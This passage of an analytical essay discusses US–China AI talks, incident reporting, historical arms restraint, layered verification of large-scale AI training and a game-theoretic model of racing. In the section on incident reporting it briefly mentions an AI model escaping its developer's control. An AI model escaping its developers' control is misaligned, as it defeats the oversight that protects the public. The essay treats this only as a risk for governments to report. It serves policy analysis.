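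These views are compatible, because a habit of talking can be useful even if it never leads to a limit. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and first relied on it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, when they used it to explain their fleets' movements to each other. The hotline helped them manage the crisis but did not limit their arsenals.

The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a hotline since 2008, but it is useful only if someone answers. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. In September 2026 the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think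 tank, told ABC News that this emphasis on military contacts and regular work between officials suggested an effort to make stability more durable than the two leaders' friendship.

AI incidents are awkward to report because a government that warns others that a model has escaped its developer's control also reveals what the model can do and how security failed. The Soviet Union faced a similar choice after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and it said nothing for two days, until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. They could expect it to work partly because fallout crosses borders, so other countries can detect an accident that a government tries to hide. An AI incident may leave no such evidence, or evidence that fits ordinary criminals equally well.

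The governments would begin to have obligations under the channel if they agreed on which incidents they must report. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the November talks take this up. The governments would define "major risk" and "serious loss of control", then decide what to report, how fast, and what should happen to a country that fails to report. A person involved on the Chinese side had told the account that there was too little time for such details in September.

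Under such rules, each government would give up some secrecy. The signalling models imply that its willingness to do so would reveal more about its intentions than another statement on human control would. A later agreement to hold back dangerous AI models could also reuse the rules' definitions, since governments would first have to agree on which models are dangerous.

Shared safety tests could carry over in the same way. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, suggests that they also discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the talks close to a real limit on companies and test whether either government wants one.

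Even if the talks continue, the two countries may disagree about where they should lead. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in late September that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main forum. A bilateral channel might be quicker, but it would be easier for one government to close than a body with many members and its own staff.

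### What past restraint can show about AI

Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* that people underestimate how often states have given up technologies that looked strategically important, so nobody should assume that AI cannot be restrained. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, makes a related argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), which includes civilian cases. One is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. American regulators held up human trials of the vaccine for about three decades.

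These cases show that people sometimes give up valuable technologies, but not that giving up worthless ones first helped them do it. American regulators had not started with a less important vaccine, and most of the governments that abandoned nuclear programmes did so for other reasons, such as cost or pressure from an ally. Maas's history is therefore better evidence that AI can be restrained than that it helps to start with easy cases.

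His 2019 article comes closer to a theory of carry-over. It argues that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions support them, and that organised communities of experts can get arms control started. Seismologists, for example, prepared the way for the test-ban treaty, and AI specialists could likewise prepare for an agreement that no government yet wants.

Verification is where preparation would matter most. Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the RAND Corporation that describes six layers of checks on large-scale AI work:

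1. Security features built into AI chips, which could help to confirm what the chips have been doing.
2. Devices attached to the cables between chips, which record what passes through.
3. Sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use.
4. Programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. Ordinary intelligence work.

Several layers are useful because a cheat has to get past all of them. If each of the six had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation and they worked independently, all six would miss it about 12 per cent of the time (0.7⁶), so the chance of detection would be about 88 per cent. In practice, some of them would fail together. A secret data centre would escape the first three, because inspectors can't attach a device to a machine they don't know about. The other three would then catch it about 66 per cent of the time, if people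 inside were still willing to talk.

Nobody has built or seriously tested much of this equipment, and Baker and colleagues warn that it would need safeguards against abuse. Their proposal is a strong argument for starting early, since a government that waits until it wants an agreement may be unable to verify one for years. But this work prepares for restraint without requiring anyone to give up an unimportant technology first.

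A modest agreement could still help by giving engineers somewhere to test monitoring devices. Two governments might each let the other monitor one data centre that does weather forecasting. They would learn whether a device can confirm what the chips are doing without copying the programs that run on them. The IAEA's inspectors practised at an American power station in 1964 for much the same purpose.

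Export controls give the United States a separate reason to pay for part of the technology, because a chip that can report its location is harder to smuggle. That spending would make a later agreement cheaper, but China may be especially reluctant to trust a device that the United States designed to enforce its own controls. In July 2025, after members of Congress had proposed requiring location checks in exported AI chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading American chip company, to ask whether its chips contained back doors. Nvidia said they did not.

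Chinese buyers have also ordered few of the best Nvidia chips they can still buy under licence. Bessent attributed this to China's effort to make its own chips, and thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. As they catch up, security features in American chips will cover less of China's computing. Engineers from both countries would then have to design the features together, or rely on monitors that work with any chip.

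### Whether AI is too valuable to compare

AI has more military uses than almost any weapon that governments have banned. Lonergan lists intelligence analysis, targeting advice, command and control, autonomous movement and routine office work, and notes that armies have already used AI for some of these in Ukraine and the Middle East. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan makes AI central. Companies also expect to earn vast sums from it. Sceptics conclude that governments' willingness to give up glass-fragment weapons and nuclear mines on the seabed is no evidence that they would give up AI.

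This argument is right about willingness, and the American and Chinese refusal to slow down fits it. But the three things that might carry over don't all depend on willingness in the same way.

Taboos are the form of restraint that a technology's high value weakens most. Gas was easier to stigmatise because many officers disliked it and civilians had no use for it. People who rely on AI at work are unlikely to come to abhor the technology itself. They may well be appalled by one use of it, such as letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, and the Lima and Shenzhen statements could strengthen that feeling. That feeling would do little to stop companies and armies from building more capable systems, just as the ban on blinding lasers left armies nearly all their other lasers. It could even make any AI weapon seem acceptable as long as a person fires it.

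An instrument that can tell what a chip is computing works equally well whatever the computation is worth. But for more valuable computations, the parties would need the instrument to be more reliable, and they would worry more about losing commercial secrets, as West Germany and Japan did over nuclear inspections. A valuable agreement also justifies spending more on inspection. The main obstacle is still the risk that inspection exposes too much, as Coe and Vaynman argue.

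Much depends on an institution's rules. A technical secretariat has no veto, unlike the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It can keep working while governments disagree, although they can still ignore it or stop funding it.

### Countless uses and few traces

A treaty can forbid an object like a landmine "under any circumstances", but an AI agreement can't copy that legal form because the same AI model may help a student with chemistry, plan deliveries and find targets. The general purpose criterion of the Chemical Weapons Convention is a better template because it allows peaceful uses. An AI agreement could similarly ban systems built specifically for forbidden tasks.

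The approach has limits, because inspectors can infer the purpose of a large enough quantity of nerve agent, whereas a single general model can serve every purpose at once. Negotiators may therefore do better to regulate how large a model companies can train, or which tests it must pass, than how people use it. The IAEA similarly keeps account of uranium in countries that have promised not to make nuclear weapons. Such a rule for AI would leave ordinary users alone but restrain the development that companies and governments value most.

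Software is harder to inspect. Someone can copy a finished model onto a few disks and carry it out of the building, and satellites can't detect this. That makes a model more like a stock of bacteria than a missile, which suggests that a ban on possessing certain models would be as hard to verify as the Biological Weapons Convention.

Training the most capable models is easier to detect. It takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, in buildings that draw enormous amounts of electricity. For this reason, Baker and colleagues limited their proposal to work on that scale. But better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so inspectors who watch only the largest data centres will miss more over time. Such a system could delay dangerous models, perhaps by years, but could not prevent them indefinitely.

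The agreements reached so far give inspectors no practice with the proposed monitoring methods. Those methods track how much computing takes place and what it is for, while the Lima and Shenzhen promises concern how armed forces use AI, which leaves the fewest traces. Officials could discuss human control for years without learning anything about inspecting a data centre. Discussing which models are dangerous, or testing monitoring equipment, would develop skills closer to those needed for an agreement to give up something valuable.

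### The fear of falling behind

Carlsmith does not think that fear of a rival makes restraint hopeless, and his example of two racing countries can be taken further. It put the risk of extinction at 50 per cent if your country rushes and wins, 60 if the rival does and 10 if neither rushes. Assume also that if both rush, each is equally likely to win, so the risk is 55 per cent. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. The risk in per cent is then

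- 60 − 50p if your country holds back, and
- 55 − 5p if it rushes.

Holding back is safer whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent, so a government that cared only about survival would need very little trust to hold back.

Governments also want to win. Suppose a government values winning as much as a 20-percentage-point reduction in risk. It will now hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 43 per cent chance that its rival will too. If winning is worth 40 points, the government would do at least as well by rushing even if it were certain that the rival would hold back.

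The value of AI therefore changes the kind of problem the countries have. Below 40 points, each would hold back if it were sure the other would too, much like the players in *One Step at a Time*. Inspection, shared tests and regular talks could help by raising p. Above 40 points, each would be tempted to rush even if it were sure the other would hold back, so reassurance alone will not restrain them. They would also need a penalty for rushing or a reason to think that winning is worth less.

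Leaders do disagree about the quantities that these invented numbers represent. A leader who thinks extinction unlikely has less to fear from a race and more to gain from winning it. Trump sounded like such a leader in his September remarks. Evidence about the dangers could change that calculation more than any number of earlier agreements, which is another reason to share tests and report incidents.

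Many agreements stay in force because a country that breaks them risks losing future cooperation. Fear of falling behind also weakens this threat. If the first country to build a far more capable AI could dominate the others, it might no longer need their cooperation. Linking an AI agreement to trade or other treaties would fail for the same reason.

Inspection could still work in those conditions if it gave warning before the cheating country had built a decisive system. If such a system took a year to build and inspectors noticed after a month, the other country would have eleven months to respond by resuming its own work or cutting off supplies. If the system took only three weeks to build, inspectors who needed a month to notice would be too late.
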